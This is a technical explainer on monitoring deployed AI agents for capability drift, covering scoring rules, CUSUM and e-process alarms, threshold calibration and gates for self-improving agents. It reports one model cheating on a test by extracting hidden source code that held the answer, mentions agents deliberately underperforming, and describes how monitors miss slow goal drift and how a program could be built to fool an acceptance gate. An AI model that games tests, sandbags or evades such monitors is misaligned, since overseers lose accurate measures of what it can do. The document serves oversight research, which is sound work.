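In June 2026, METR tried to estimate $h$ for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a much wider interval, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

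An agent that starts to cheat can thus appear to gain or lose ability, depending on the scoring rule. Suppose the maintenance agent honestly passed 80 of its 200 tasks (40%) at approval. It now cheats on 30 tasks, 10 it used to pass and 20 it used to fail, and its other results are unchanged. Its score is 35% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if it counts as success, and 41% if the operator discards those tasks. The operator should choose the scoring rule at approval and keep it, and should record the amount of cheating separately, because a rise in cheating is a reason to act regardless of the pass rate.

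Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) found that, for recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The same multiple of a horizon can also represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A drift rule that allows "at most a doubling" would be strict in one range and lax in another, so pass rates on each type of task are a better basis for a trigger.

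### Telling a changed agent from a changed test

A different harness, budget or scoring rule counts as drift only if the change affects the deployed agent. Upgrading the test harness alone could raise the score by 15 points while the deployed agent's capabilities stay the same, whereas installing the same upgrade in the deployed agent would change them.

One way to separate changes in the agent from changes in the test is to keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, including its model version, harness, memory and skills, and test it alongside the current one. Suppose the approved agent originally scored 40%, the frozen copy now scores 46% and the current agent scores 55%. The test has become about six points easier, and the agent has improved by about nine. All three scores are noisy, so small differences mean little. The method stops working once the provider withdraws the old model version.

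A grader can also change, for example when someone fixes its code or a provider updates the model that does the grading. The operator can check for this without rerunning the agent by saving the answers the agent gave when it was approved and grading them again. If the grader first passed 80 of the 200 patches and now passes 90 of the same 200, it has become more lenient by five percentage points.

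### Ceilings and floors

A test can't measure gains in an agent that already passes nearly everything. For example, on ARC-AGI-3, changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only three in the Provider Adapter harness, where the model was already close to 100%.

METR has had the same problem with its time horizons. For much of 2026, it used a suite of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and it called measurements above 16 hours with that suite unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the method can only set an upper bound if the model fails some tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR's interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

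METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, published in November 2026. One task was to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. A test set made up only of tasks that code can check would not have revealed this weakness.

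The operator needs a new baseline when the probe tasks change. Replacing 50 easy tasks with hard ones will lower the pass rate even if the agent hasn't changed. The operator can get the new baseline by running the frozen copy on the new tasks.

Tasks can also be too hard to measure an agent's ability. An agent that fails all 40 security tasks at approval may still be able to find security holes, because an agent with a true success rate of 7% would fail all 40 about one time in twenty. Adding a few easier tasks of the same kind would show how close the agent is to succeeding.

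### Leaked tasks and weak elicitation

Probe tasks become less reliable with use. The agent may save notes during one test and find them during the next, which the operator can prevent by testing a copy of the agent and deleting the copy afterwards. The tasks may also reach a public website and then a new model's training data. METR keeps about 85% of its task suite private.

A reserve set of tasks helps to detect whether the regular test tasks have leaked. The operator measures a baseline on 100 extra tasks at approval, then leaves them unused for months before running them again. If the pass rate has risen from 40% to 55% on the regular tasks but only from 40% to 41% on the reserve tasks, the agent has probably memorised the regular ones. With 100 tasks, this is only a rough check.

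Weak elicitation causes the opposite error, a baseline that is too low. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. If the operator approves the maintenance agent after testing it with a poor prompt and a tight token limit, a better prompt or a higher limit may later reveal an ability that the model had all along. The trigger should fire, because the deployed agent has changed, but the approval was based on an underestimate.

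For skills that could do serious harm, the operator should therefore try several prompts, harness settings and budgets at approval, and record the best result alongside the everyday one. Later tests must use the same number of attempts. Liu also scored each task by the better of the two effort settings, which gave 90.6% at 1,024 tokens, compared with 54.7% and 75.0% for the settings separately. Two independent attempts with those success rates would reach about 89% by chance, so nearly all of the rise comes from having a second try. Even thorough testing may miss a skill if the agent deliberately underperforms.

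### Probe tasks or signals from ordinary work

A full round of probe tasks costs the operator $50, while the agent's ordinary work produces data at almost no extra cost. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) proposes scoring each completed interaction, for example on reliability or task performance, and watching the sequence of scores for a lasting shift.

| Source | Extra cost | What it can detect | What it misses |
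|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled probe tasks | high | changed success on the skills tested | skills outside the test set; changes between rounds |
| Success of ordinary jobs | low, if someone already records outcomes | large changes in everyday skills | skills the work doesn't use; effects of a changing mix of jobs |
| Tool-use frequencies | very low | a new tool or way of working | whether the new way works better |
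| Task lengths | very low | faster or slower work | whether the agent, the server or the jobs changed |
| Embeddings of reasoning text | low | a new style or approach | ability that changes without a change in wording |

The main advantage of measuring ordinary work is volume. If the maintenance agent completes 40 repairs a day, the operator has 400 results in ten days without running any probes. But the mix of jobs can change. Suppose the agent succeeds at 90% of easy repairs and 40% of hard ones. If the mix shifts from half easy to four-fifths easy, its overall success rate rises from 65% to 80%, although its ability hasn't changed. Comparing easy and hard repairs separately fixes this, provided someone classifies them the same way each month. Xie notes that a shift may come from the model, the prompts, the retrieval system, the tools or user feedback, and that a passive signal alone often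 won't show which.

Embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent a text's meaning, let an operator compare this month's reasoning with last month's. This requires access to the reasoning, which providers may withhold. ARC Prize, for example, could not see the hidden reasoning that its Provider Adapter harness preserved. Wording can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. In the puzzle games, Astra wrote its notes in a compact shorthand of its own, and a switch to such a style would probably change the embeddings greatly even if the agent played no better.

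Passive data and tests can also give different results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from ordinary work at OpenAI and Google shows AI completing much shorter tasks than METR's results would suggest. He adds that, at 80% success, the task length OpenAI measured internally grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. He considers the workplace data more accurate, which is reasonable for judging an agent's usefulness, because real jobs are messier than test tasks. But people choose which jobs to give an AI, so workplace data reflects their choices as well as the AI's ability.

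The disagreement can also favour passive signals, as it did in the Claude Code episode, when users' complaints were ahead of Anthropic's own tests.

Passive signals don't measure dangerous skills that an agent never uses in its normal work, though, and collecting more data doesn't help. Nobody asks the maintenance agent to look for security holes, so its daily work gives no success rate for that skill. Its success rate at fixing bugs isn't a substitute, because ability can vary widely between domains. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks.

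The operator can use ordinary repairs as the daily check on bug fixing, and run an extra round of probe tasks when a passive signal shifts. The 40 security tasks need a fixed schedule, because nothing in the daily work would prompt a test. Running them costs $10 a week, but 40 tasks will reliably detect only a large jump in capability.

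## Setting the threshold for a drift alarm

Each scheduled run of the probe tasks is another chance of a false alarm. If the operator runs an independent test each day at the usual 5% significance level, the probability that an unchanged agent goes 30 days without an alarm is $0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$, so the chance of at least one false halt is 79%.

A stricter daily test reduces false alarms but can take weeks to detect a real change. If the operator divides the 5% by 30, each test has at most a 0.17% chance of raising a false alarm. If the maintenance agent attempts 20 randomly chosen probe tasks a day, for $5, and its baseline pass rate is 40%, the stricter test raises an alarm only when the agent passes at least 15 tasks. If the true pass rate rises to 50%, the agent reaches 15 on about 2% of days, so the alarm takes 48 days on average.

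The strict test is weak because it uses only one day's results at a time. Twelve passes a day for two weeks would be overwhelming evidence of a change, yet the test would never fire. Sequential change detection combines evidence across days. In Xie's description, the alarm sounds the first time a running statistic, computed from all the results so far, exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold increases the mean time to a false alarm but also the detection delay.

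### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The classic method is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a score $S_t$, starting from $S_0 = 0$:

$$S_t = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t \ge h.$$

Here $x_t$ is the result of probe $t$, $p_0(x_t)$ is the probability of that result at the baseline, and $p_1(x_t)$ is its probability after the change the operator wants to detect. The logarithm is natural. The score rises when a result is more likely after the change than at the baseline, and falls when it is less likely.

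If the alarm is set to detect a rise in the pass rate from 40% to 50%, each pass adds $\ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223$ to the score and each failure subtracts 0.182. A pass, a failure and two more passes take the score to 0.49. Three failures would then bring it to −0.06, but the maximum in the formula holds it at zero. A long quiet period therefore can't push the score so far below zero that it hides a later change.

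If nothing changes, the mean time to a false alarm is at least $e^h$ probes. If the change does happen, the detection delay is about

$$\frac{h}{D}, \qquad D = \sum_x p_1(x)\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which in this setting is the average amount by which each probe raises the score after the change. For a rise to 50% it is $0.5 \times 0.223 - 0.5 \times 0.182 = 0.0204$. With $h = \ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, the delay is $6.9/0.0204 \approx 340$ probes. The same calculation for other changes gives:

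| Rise in pass rate, from 40% to | $D$ | Probes to detect it | Time at 20 probes a day | Cost of the probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0051 | about 1,340 | 67 days | $335 |
| 50% | 0.0204 | about 340 | 17 days | $85 |
| 60% | 0.081 | about 85 | 4 days | $21 |
| 80% | 0.335 | about 21 | 1 day | $5 |

CUSUM catches jumps quickly and small changes slowly. A more sophisticated statistic would not help much. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, cite a 1971 result by Lorden that, for a mean time to false alarm of $A$, the best achievable delay is about $\ln A / D$. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of $A$, making false alarms much rarer adds fairly little delay. Raising the threshold $h$ from $\ln 1000$ to $\ln 10{,}000$ makes the guaranteed mean time to a false alarm ten times longer but the delay only a third longer.

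The guarantee is also very conservative. A standard approximation for the mean time to a false alarm is $e^h/a$ probes, where $a$ is the average fall in the score per probe while nothing has changed. For the detector above, $a$ is 0.0201, so a threshold of $\ln 1000$ should give about one false alarm per 50,000 probes, or one in nearly seven years at 20 probes a day. An operator who would accept one false alarm per 1,000 probes could use a threshold of about 3, which cuts the delay from 340 probes to about 150. Such a threshold is worth checking by simulation, which takes little computing time because it needs only random passes and failures.

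### Which change to look for

The operator has to choose $p_1$ without knowing what change will occur. It should be set at the smallest change that matters, because setting it too low is safer than setting it too high. A detector set for a rise to 50% takes about 49 probes to notice a rise to 80%, while one set for 80% takes 21. But the detector set for 80% adds 0.69 to its score for a pass and subtracts 1.10 for a failure. If the pass rate rises only to 50%, the score falls by 0.2 per probe on average, and only a lucky run of passes can set off the alarm.

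Many agents already contain badly set detectors of this kind. Zhou and colleagues studied systems that reuse stored solutions and drop one when its failures outweigh its successes. For a solution that is normally right 95% of the time, a counter that weighs failures and successes equally is a CUSUM designed to detect a fall to 5%. If the underlying facts change and accuracy falls only to 75%, successes still outnumber failures three to one, so the counter's evidence of staleness keeps shrinking. The correct weighting for this smaller fall counts one failure as about seven successes. At a rate of one wrongly dropped solution per 160,000 uses, it detects the fall in 41 uses, 5.7 times faster than equal weights. In their tests on five language models, two counters modelled on published systems served 7 to 13.5 times as many outdated answers as a properly calibrated rule. The maintenance agent's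 skills could go stale in the same way.

The baseline needs as much care as $p_1$. A detector set to detect a rise in the pass rate from 40% to 50% has a score that increases on average whenever the true rate is above 45%. The agent's 80 passes out of 200 are compatible with a true rate of 47%. If that was the rate all along, the score climbs by 0.008 per probe and causes a false alarm after about 840 probes, or six weeks. An error of that size is tolerable in a single test, but it accumulates in a detector that sums evidence over many probes. This is another reason to measure the baseline on several thousand tasks.

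A CUSUM that detects rises does not detect falls, so each skill needs one for each direction. Three skills therefore have six scores, and any of them can raise a false alarm. The operator can keep the combined guarantee at 1,000 probes by raising $h$ to $\ln 6000 \approx 8.7$, which makes each detection delay about a quarter longer.

### Creep and moving baselines

Suppose the agent's pass rate rises one percentage point a week and the operator runs 140 probes a week. With the baseline fixed at 40%, the score starts to climb after week 5 and reaches 6.9 around week 10, when the pass rate is 50%.

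A baseline that moves every week lets such creep through, and averaging over several weeks barely helps. Suppose the detector looks for a rise of ten points above the average pass rate of the previous four weeks:

| Week | True pass rate | Gap from the fixed baseline | Moving baseline | Gap from the moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5 points | 42.5% | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 50% | 10 points | 47.5% | 2.5 points |
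| 20 | 60% | 20 points | 57.5% | 2.5 points |
| 40 | 80% | 40 points | 77.5% | 2.5 points |

The gap never exceeds 2.5 points. The score of a detector for ten-point rises tends to grow only when the gap is above about five points, so the detector probably won't raise an alarm while the agent's pass rate doubles. More probes won't help, because they only measure the same small gap more precisely.

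Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, found a similar weakness when testing monitors on real agent runs. The main monitor predicts each step's telemetry (such as its text, latency and tool use) from the steps before it and feeds the size of the error into a CUSUM. In four of the five collections of runs that contained abrupt changes of goal, it caught 66% to 86% of them. Neither this monitor nor any other of its type that Dubey tested caught slow goal drift, because each step was close to what the previous steps predicted, which left little error for the CUSUM to add up.

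A moving baseline is still useful for signals from ordinary work, where a fixed one would eventually raise an alarm because the mix of jobs had changed. The operator could use a moving baseline to detect sudden changes in tool use and keep a fixed one for the probe tasks.

### Evidence that an operator may check at any time

CUSUM controls how often false alarms occur, but an unchanged agent will still trigger one if it runs long enough. An e-process limits the chance that a false alarm ever occurs, no matter how often the operator checks or when they stop.

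The idea is easiest to follow as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each probe, stakes part of it on a pass:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\big(1 + \lambda_t (x_t - p_0)\big), \qquad W_0 = 1,$$

where $W_t$ is the gambler's wealth, $x_t$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, $p_0$ is the baseline pass rate, and $\lambda_t$ sets the size of the bet. If the pass rate really is $p_0$, the average of $x_t - p_0$ is zero and no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then limits the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ to at most $\alpha$. An operator who raises the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the agent's whole life.

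With $\lambda_t = 0.417$ and a baseline of 40%, each pass multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.25 and each failure by 0.833. CUSUM adds the logarithms of these two numbers. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses this connection to explain the $e^h$ guarantee. In its explanation, a new gambler joins with $1 before every probe. After $t$ probes the gamblers have brought in $t$ dollars, and if nothing has changed, their combined wealth is still $t$ dollars on average. CUSUM tracks the richest gambler, so an alarm at $h = \ln 1000$ sounds only once one gambler has $1,000. If nothing has changed, the gamblers will on average have brought in at least $1,000 by then, which takes at least 1,000 probes.

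A single gambler loses money while the agent is unchanged and has to win it back after a change, a delay that the queue of new gamblers avoids. With fixed bets, 300 probes of an unchanged agent would shrink the first dollar to about a quarter of a cent. If the pass rate then rose to 50%, reaching $20 would take about 440 more probes, three times as many as for someone who started betting when the change happened. Adjusting the bets to past results reduces the loss, because the gambler can stake almost nothing while there is no sign of a change.

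Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested an e-process against two other methods. The experiment concerned changes in a judge, a language model that scores another system's answers. Li had the judge repeatedly re-score a fixed set of 200 items that people had already scored. The product can't affect these items, so a lasting change in the gap between judge and people must come from the judge. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items of ordinary work, with one of the fixed items re-scored after every five. In streams with a change, the judge changed at item 300. Li ran 60 streams per condition on two datasets, one of assistant answers and one of summaries. Li tested one simulated change to the judge and two real ones, a stricter scoring prompt and the replacement of one version of Google's Gemini model by another. The version change was the subtler of the two real ones, and the methods handled it as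 follows:

| Method | False alarms (answers / summaries) | Version change detected | Median delay in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-test on a rolling window, repeated at every observation | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 130 / 168 |
| Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 555 / 550 |
| e-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 498 / 555 |

The z-test's short delays are misleading because 16 of its 60 alarms in the streams of answers came before the judge had changed. Li calls the repeated z-test the industry default without citing evidence, and it is a weak baseline because it doesn't correct for repeated looks at the data. Page-Hinkley, a fairer comparison, kept false alarms low but missed most of the version changes, which moved the average scores by less than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sixty streams are also too few to measure a low false-alarm rate precisely. Two false alarms in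 60 are compatible with a true rate of about 10%, the limit Li's e-process guarantees.

Li's full design runs a second e-process on the product's own scores and uses the order of the alarms to decide what changed. If the judge's alarm comes first, or within a set window after the product's, the verdict is that the judge changed. This works only if the judge's detector is fast enough. When Li cut the fixed set to 50 items and re-scored one only every 20 items, the system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 cases where a simulated change had affected only the judge. An operator who uses a model to grade the probe tasks could copy the design by halting the agent at the first alarm, then waiting for the window to close before deciding whether the agent or the grader had changed.

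The guarantee of an e-process depends on three conditions. The scores must have known limits, as pass/fail results do. The gambler must choose each bet before seeing the result. If the agent has not changed, its expected next result, given everything that has happened so far, must equal the baseline. Drawing each probe at random from the pool helps to ensure this, whereas running all the easy tasks first would increase the gambler's wealth even if the agent had not changed.

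The last condition also requires an exact baseline. Li gets one by averaging the original judge's scores over the whole fixed set, but this average is exact only if an unchanged judge gives the same scores every time. The maintenance agent's results vary from run to run, so its baseline is always an estimate. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues replace the exact baseline with a sample of earlier data and prove that the false-alarm guarantee holds in the limit of a large sample. In their tests, 30 observations were enough, but that may not be true for pass rates, since 30 probes would leave the agent's baseline uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way.

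### Thresholds that don't fit the data

A sound method can still fail if its threshold comes from the wrong data. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) shows a serious failure of this kind in a simulation of 17 agents at a financial institution. The monitor turns each agent's written reasoning into a vector of 128 numbers, then measures the distance between the average of 500 approved runs and the average of the latest 100 runs. An alarm threshold needs to reflect how large that distance gets by chance.

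A common way to estimate the typical distance for an unchanged agent is to split the 500 approved runs in half and compare the two averages. In operation, however, the alarm compares the average of all 500 approved runs with an average of only 100 new ones, which is noisier than an average of 250. The noise in the distance is proportional to $1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012$ in operation and to $1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008$ in the calibration, so the typical distance for an unchanged agent is 50% larger in operation than in the calibration. Because the distance adds up noise from all 128 numbers, it stays close to its typical value, and a threshold meant to flag 5% of readings from unchanged agents flagged about 90%.

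The remedy is to simulate the real comparison using only approved runs. Narayanan and Nagaraj draw 500 runs and then 100 runs at random from the approved set, with repeats allowed, and record the distance between the two averages. They do this 1,000 times and set the threshold at the level that only 5% of the distances exceed. All ten unchanged agents stayed below the thresholds set this way, and all seven changed agents exceeded theirs by a factor of 3.3 or more.

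The simulation used artificial vectors and large changes, so we can learn little from it about borderline cases. The 5% chance of a false flag applies to each reading, so if the operator takes a reading from new runs every day, the chance of at least one false flag within a month is back to 79%.

A drift alarm can limit the damage its flags cause by using two levels. A reading between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold is a soft flag, which leaves the agent running while a person reviews a sample of its reasoning. A reading above 1.5 times the threshold is a hard flag, which takes the agent offline. A soft flag that stays unresolved for too long also takes the agent offline. A single threshold would have to trigger both the review and the halt, even though only the halt interrupts the agent's work.

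The maintenance agent could use two levels of its CUSUM score in the same way. A soft flag at 3 would raise a false alarm about every 50 days and catch a rise to 50% in about a week. It might suspend the agent's permission to publish patches and start a full round of probes. A hard flag at 6.9 would take 17 days to catch the same rise, but it would rarely halt the agent by mistake.

A threshold can also stop working when the model changes. Dubey set a monitor's threshold on healthy runs of Qwen2.5 7B, then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B on the same tasks. The monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. It scored a failed run higher than a healthy one only 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, it scored the failed run higher 88.5% of the time. Needing recalibration after every change of model is a serious weakness in a drift alarm, because such changes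 are among the main events it has to catch. Pass rates on probe tasks are more robust because a pass means the same thing for every model.

In the same work, simple exact checks did better than the statistical monitor wherever they applied. These checks recalculated the agent's totals from the data its tools had returned, and caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54%, with 11 false alarms.

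Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran a stricter test of transfer. Models answered questions about a changing budget or inventory over 100 turns, and in some conversations the questions became harder at set points. Şenol developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM on accuracy detected 6 of 18 changes for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B within 33 turns, even though it used the correct answers, which a deployed system usually lacks. A rule based on the coherence of the models' reasoning detected 11 changes for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but it also fired in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations where nothing had changed.

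A design fault caused part of the failure. The CUSUM needed 20 turns to fill its window and then discarded the next 20 readings, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, but the first change in some conversations came at turn 34. A corrected version detected 14 and 15 of the 18 changes but raised false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged Llama conversations.

The rest was mostly a shortage of data. With accuracy at 80% and a window of 20 answers, one check can reliably detect only a drop of 24 points or more. Allowing for 67 checks raises that minimum to 38 points, and pooling 18 conversations then lowers it to 9. Şenol also had only 12 unchanged conversations per model for measuring false alarms. Even if none had set off an alarm, the actual false-alarm rate could have been as high as 22%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 unchanged runs with no alarms.

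When the models kept the full conversation history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, before the detectors had a baseline. An operator who starts recording a baseline only after deployment could likewise mistake an agent that has already deteriorated for a normal one.

A monitor that watches a single run also needs the run to continue for a while after something goes wrong. Dubey analysed a public collection of 771 failed agent runs and found that 61% ended within three steps of the first sign of trouble. The main monitor, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, detected only about 5% of the failures.

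### Weighing a false halt against a missed change

The operator can choose $h$ by adding up the expected cost of both errors. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false halt, $C_M$ the cost of an undetected change for each probe that passes before the alarm, and $\nu$ the chance of a change at any given probe. The expected cost per probe is then about

$$C_F \, a e^{-h} + \nu \, C_M \frac{h}{D},$$

where the first term is the cost of a false halt divided by the mean time to one, and the second is the cost of the detection delay. Raising $h$ reduces the first term and increases the second, and the total is lowest at

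$$h = \ln \frac{C_F \, a D}{\nu \, C_M}.$$

Suppose a false halt of the maintenance agent costs $2,000 in lost work and retesting, and a rise to 50% happens once every 100 days on average. With 20 probes a day, the best threshold depends on the cost of a missed change as follows:

| Cost of an undetected change | Best $h$ | Mean time to a false halt | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 a day | 8.1 | 22 years | 20 days |
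| $100 a day | 5.8 | 2.2 years | 14 days |
| $1,000 a day | 3.5 | 12 weeks | 9 days |

The operator can estimate quite well how much time a false halt wastes, since each one leaves a record of idle hours and staff time. Halting can also do damage. *The Law of Stop* gives the example of the emergency button on an escalator, which can injure riders if someone presses it for no reason. An agent that stops halfway through replacing a component may leave the company's software broken.

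The harm from a missed change is much harder to estimate, because the operator learns of a missed change only if it causes visible harm. *The Law of Stop* analyses 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and finds that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. But a collection of harmful incidents leaves out the agents that changed without hurting anyone, so it can't show how often changes are missed or how much harm they do on average. The harm also depends on which skill changed. An agent that gets better at fixing bugs may save the company money, whereas one that gets better at finding security holes may do no harm for a year and then cause a disaster.

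An operator who can't estimate $C_M$ can instead decide how many false halts a year are tolerable, then check whether the resulting detection delay is acceptable for each skill. For the security tasks, with 40 probes a week and $h = \ln 1000$, a rise from 15% to 45% takes about 27 probes to detect, or less than a week. A rise from 15% to 20% takes about 760 probes, or 19 weeks. Lowering the threshold to 3 still leaves a delay of eight weeks. Keeping the threshold at $\ln 1000$ and running 200 security probes a week, for $50, shortens the 19-week delay to four weeks.

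## Stop rules for agents that are meant to improve

The operator lets the maintenance agent rewrite its skills so that it will get better at its job. Suppose its success rate at fixing bugs rises from 50% to 65%. A drift trigger that fires on any change would halt the agent for doing what the operator wanted. But if the operator raised the tolerance on every skill enough to allow this gain, the agent could also become 15 points better at finding security holes without setting off the trigger.

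An operator can restrict which parts of itself the agent may change, cap only a few dangerous abilities, or retest the agent after every change. Each approach fails in a different way, so the operator will probably need to combine all three.

### Permitting only listed changes

Under this approach, only what the operator has listed can change. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes Antahkarana, software for running agents that can propose changes to themselves. In its first form of self-improvement, the system could propose changes only to policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category of action. The proposal format has no terms for the code that judges proposals, so the system cannot express a change to that code.

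A change that loosens the policy always needs a person's approval, but one that makes it stricter can take effect automatically. Fixed code decides which kind of change it is by comparing the old and new rules, regardless of the proposal's description. In one demonstration, the system used evidence of near misses to lower its threshold for notifying someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59. The change took effect automatically because it made the policy stricter.

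An agent that can only tighten its own rules becomes more cautious but not more capable. To improve at its work, it needs a more open-ended entry on its list of permitted changes. The list is then a weak safeguard, because it limits where the agent can make changes but not what those changes do. For the maintenance agent, the entry "may write skills" covers both a note on fixing date errors and a procedure for finding security holes.

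### Capping dangerous abilities

A ceiling suits an improving agent better. The operator could let bug fixing improve without limit and halt the agent only if its success rate at finding security holes exceeds, say, 20%.

The operator then has to decide what to do when the data can't show whether the agent is below the ceiling. At approval, the agent found 6 of the 40 holes in the probe tasks, or 15%. A true rate as high as about 30% could have produced that result, so the operator doesn't know that the agent started below the ceiling. A score of 15% on about 200 tasks would lower the upper end of the range of plausible true rates to roughly 20%. A cautious operator halts the agent when the upper end of that range passes the ceiling, so that a shortage of data counts against the agent.

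A capability ceiling protects only against abilities that someone thought to name, and it doesn't detect when the agent gets worse. Abilities also overlap. An agent that gets better at reading unfamiliar code will probably get better at both fixing bugs and finding security holes, and a ceiling on either skill would then stop progress on both.

### Retesting after every change

Recertification means testing a changed agent again and approving a new baseline for it. For an agent that changes itself, this becomes a loop in which the agent proposes a change, the harness tests it, and a fixed rule accepts it or rolls it back. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built such a loop:

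1. The harness scores the agent's work after each turn and looks for a stall or a drop.
2. If it finds one, it files a notice with the evidence where the agent can read it.
3. The agent writes a rule in plain language that is meant to prevent the failure. The rule takes effect provisionally.
4. The harness replays up to three sessions that contain the same kind of failure, and up to two "protected" sessions that include work the agent did well, with the new rule in force. It then keeps the rule or retires it.

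The agent cannot edit the scoring, the saved sessions or the acceptance rule. If $\Delta_j(s)$ is the change in score $j$ on session $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the harness keeps the proposed rule when

$$\Delta_{\text{target}}(s) \ge 0.05 \ \text{ for at least one failed session } s, \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_j(s) > -0.05 \ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } j.$$

The rule has to help with the problem that prompted it and must not do noticeable damage anywhere else that the harness looks.

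In 16 runs across three benchmark families and four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the harness kept 1,244. The harness made 803 of these decisions by replay. Of the rules it replayed, 631 improved the failure they targeted, but a third of them (211) damaged something that had worked before. A gate that tested only whether a rule fixed its own problem would have kept all 211. The true share is probably higher than a third, because the harness checked at most two protected sessions per rule.

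The loop is much weaker without replay. For one benchmark of command-line tasks, replay would have meant rebuilding the whole environment for every rule, so the harness instead checked the next three sessions for the same failure. This method doesn't check for side effects, and the harness retired no rules in those four runs.

Agents with the harness scored higher on task completion than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues did not run a version that kept every proposed rule, so the gate's contribution to the gain is unknown. Total spending rose by 72%, and runs took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

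### Changes that pass separately and fail together

Rules that pass the gate individually can still do harm as they accumulate. In one of the 16 runs, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, all of which had passed the gate, while the agent's score went from 0.017 above that of its counterpart without the harness to 0.016 below it. The harness also retested the full set of rules on saved sessions, but it checked for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single session, and this decline was smaller and spread over many tasks.

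*Artifact-to-Capability* (Ban, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker case, in which an agent learned freestyle Gomoku, a board game won by the first player to get five stones in a row. The agent stored its skills as small programs and wrote a script that called them in a fixed order. The script first checked whether the opponent was about to win and, if so, blocked. That is reasonable when only the opponent can win. But one of the skills steered games into positions where both players could win on their next move, and the script then blocked instead of winning. The agent missed the winning move in all 20 test games and lost every one, but won all 20 when that skill was removed.

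An operator therefore has to retest the whole agent as well as its latest change. If the maintenance agent revises three skills a day, a full round of probe tasks after each revision would cost $150 a day, more than the agent's working budget. To spend less, the operator could run a short test on every change and a full round after every 20 changes.

If an agent's useless changes are tested repeatedly, some will be accepted by chance, just as repeated tests of an unchanged agent raise false alarms. At a 5% error rate, about five out of 100 useless changes will be accepted.

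Soni tries to make the gate harder to game. The developer writes the acceptance tests for a new ability before building it, so nobody can fit the tests to the result, and every later change must also pass all the earlier tests. A proposal to change a policy rule must also include a prediction of its effect, and the system closes the proposal if the measured effect differs. The developer tests the checkers with deliberately broken designs, which they must reject. Antahkarana later became able to improve its abilities as well as its policy, under stricter conditions. The gate accepts only a strict gain in independently verified correctness, and the system can undo any accepted change in one step.

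In one run with a small model, accuracy on questions held back for testing rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that only made the model sound more confident and another that lowered its accuracy. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run graded by the system's own developer. Soni acknowledges that self-grading is the main limitation.

### Proxy drift: better scores from a worse agent

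Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can always reach a decision and accept a new program exactly when it is better than the old one. Given any gate that always decides, someone can write a program that runs the gate on its own code and then works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help, and hiding the gate's code only makes such a program harder to find. This proof doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person. They then prove that even a flawless gate can approve a series of changes that makes the agent worse.

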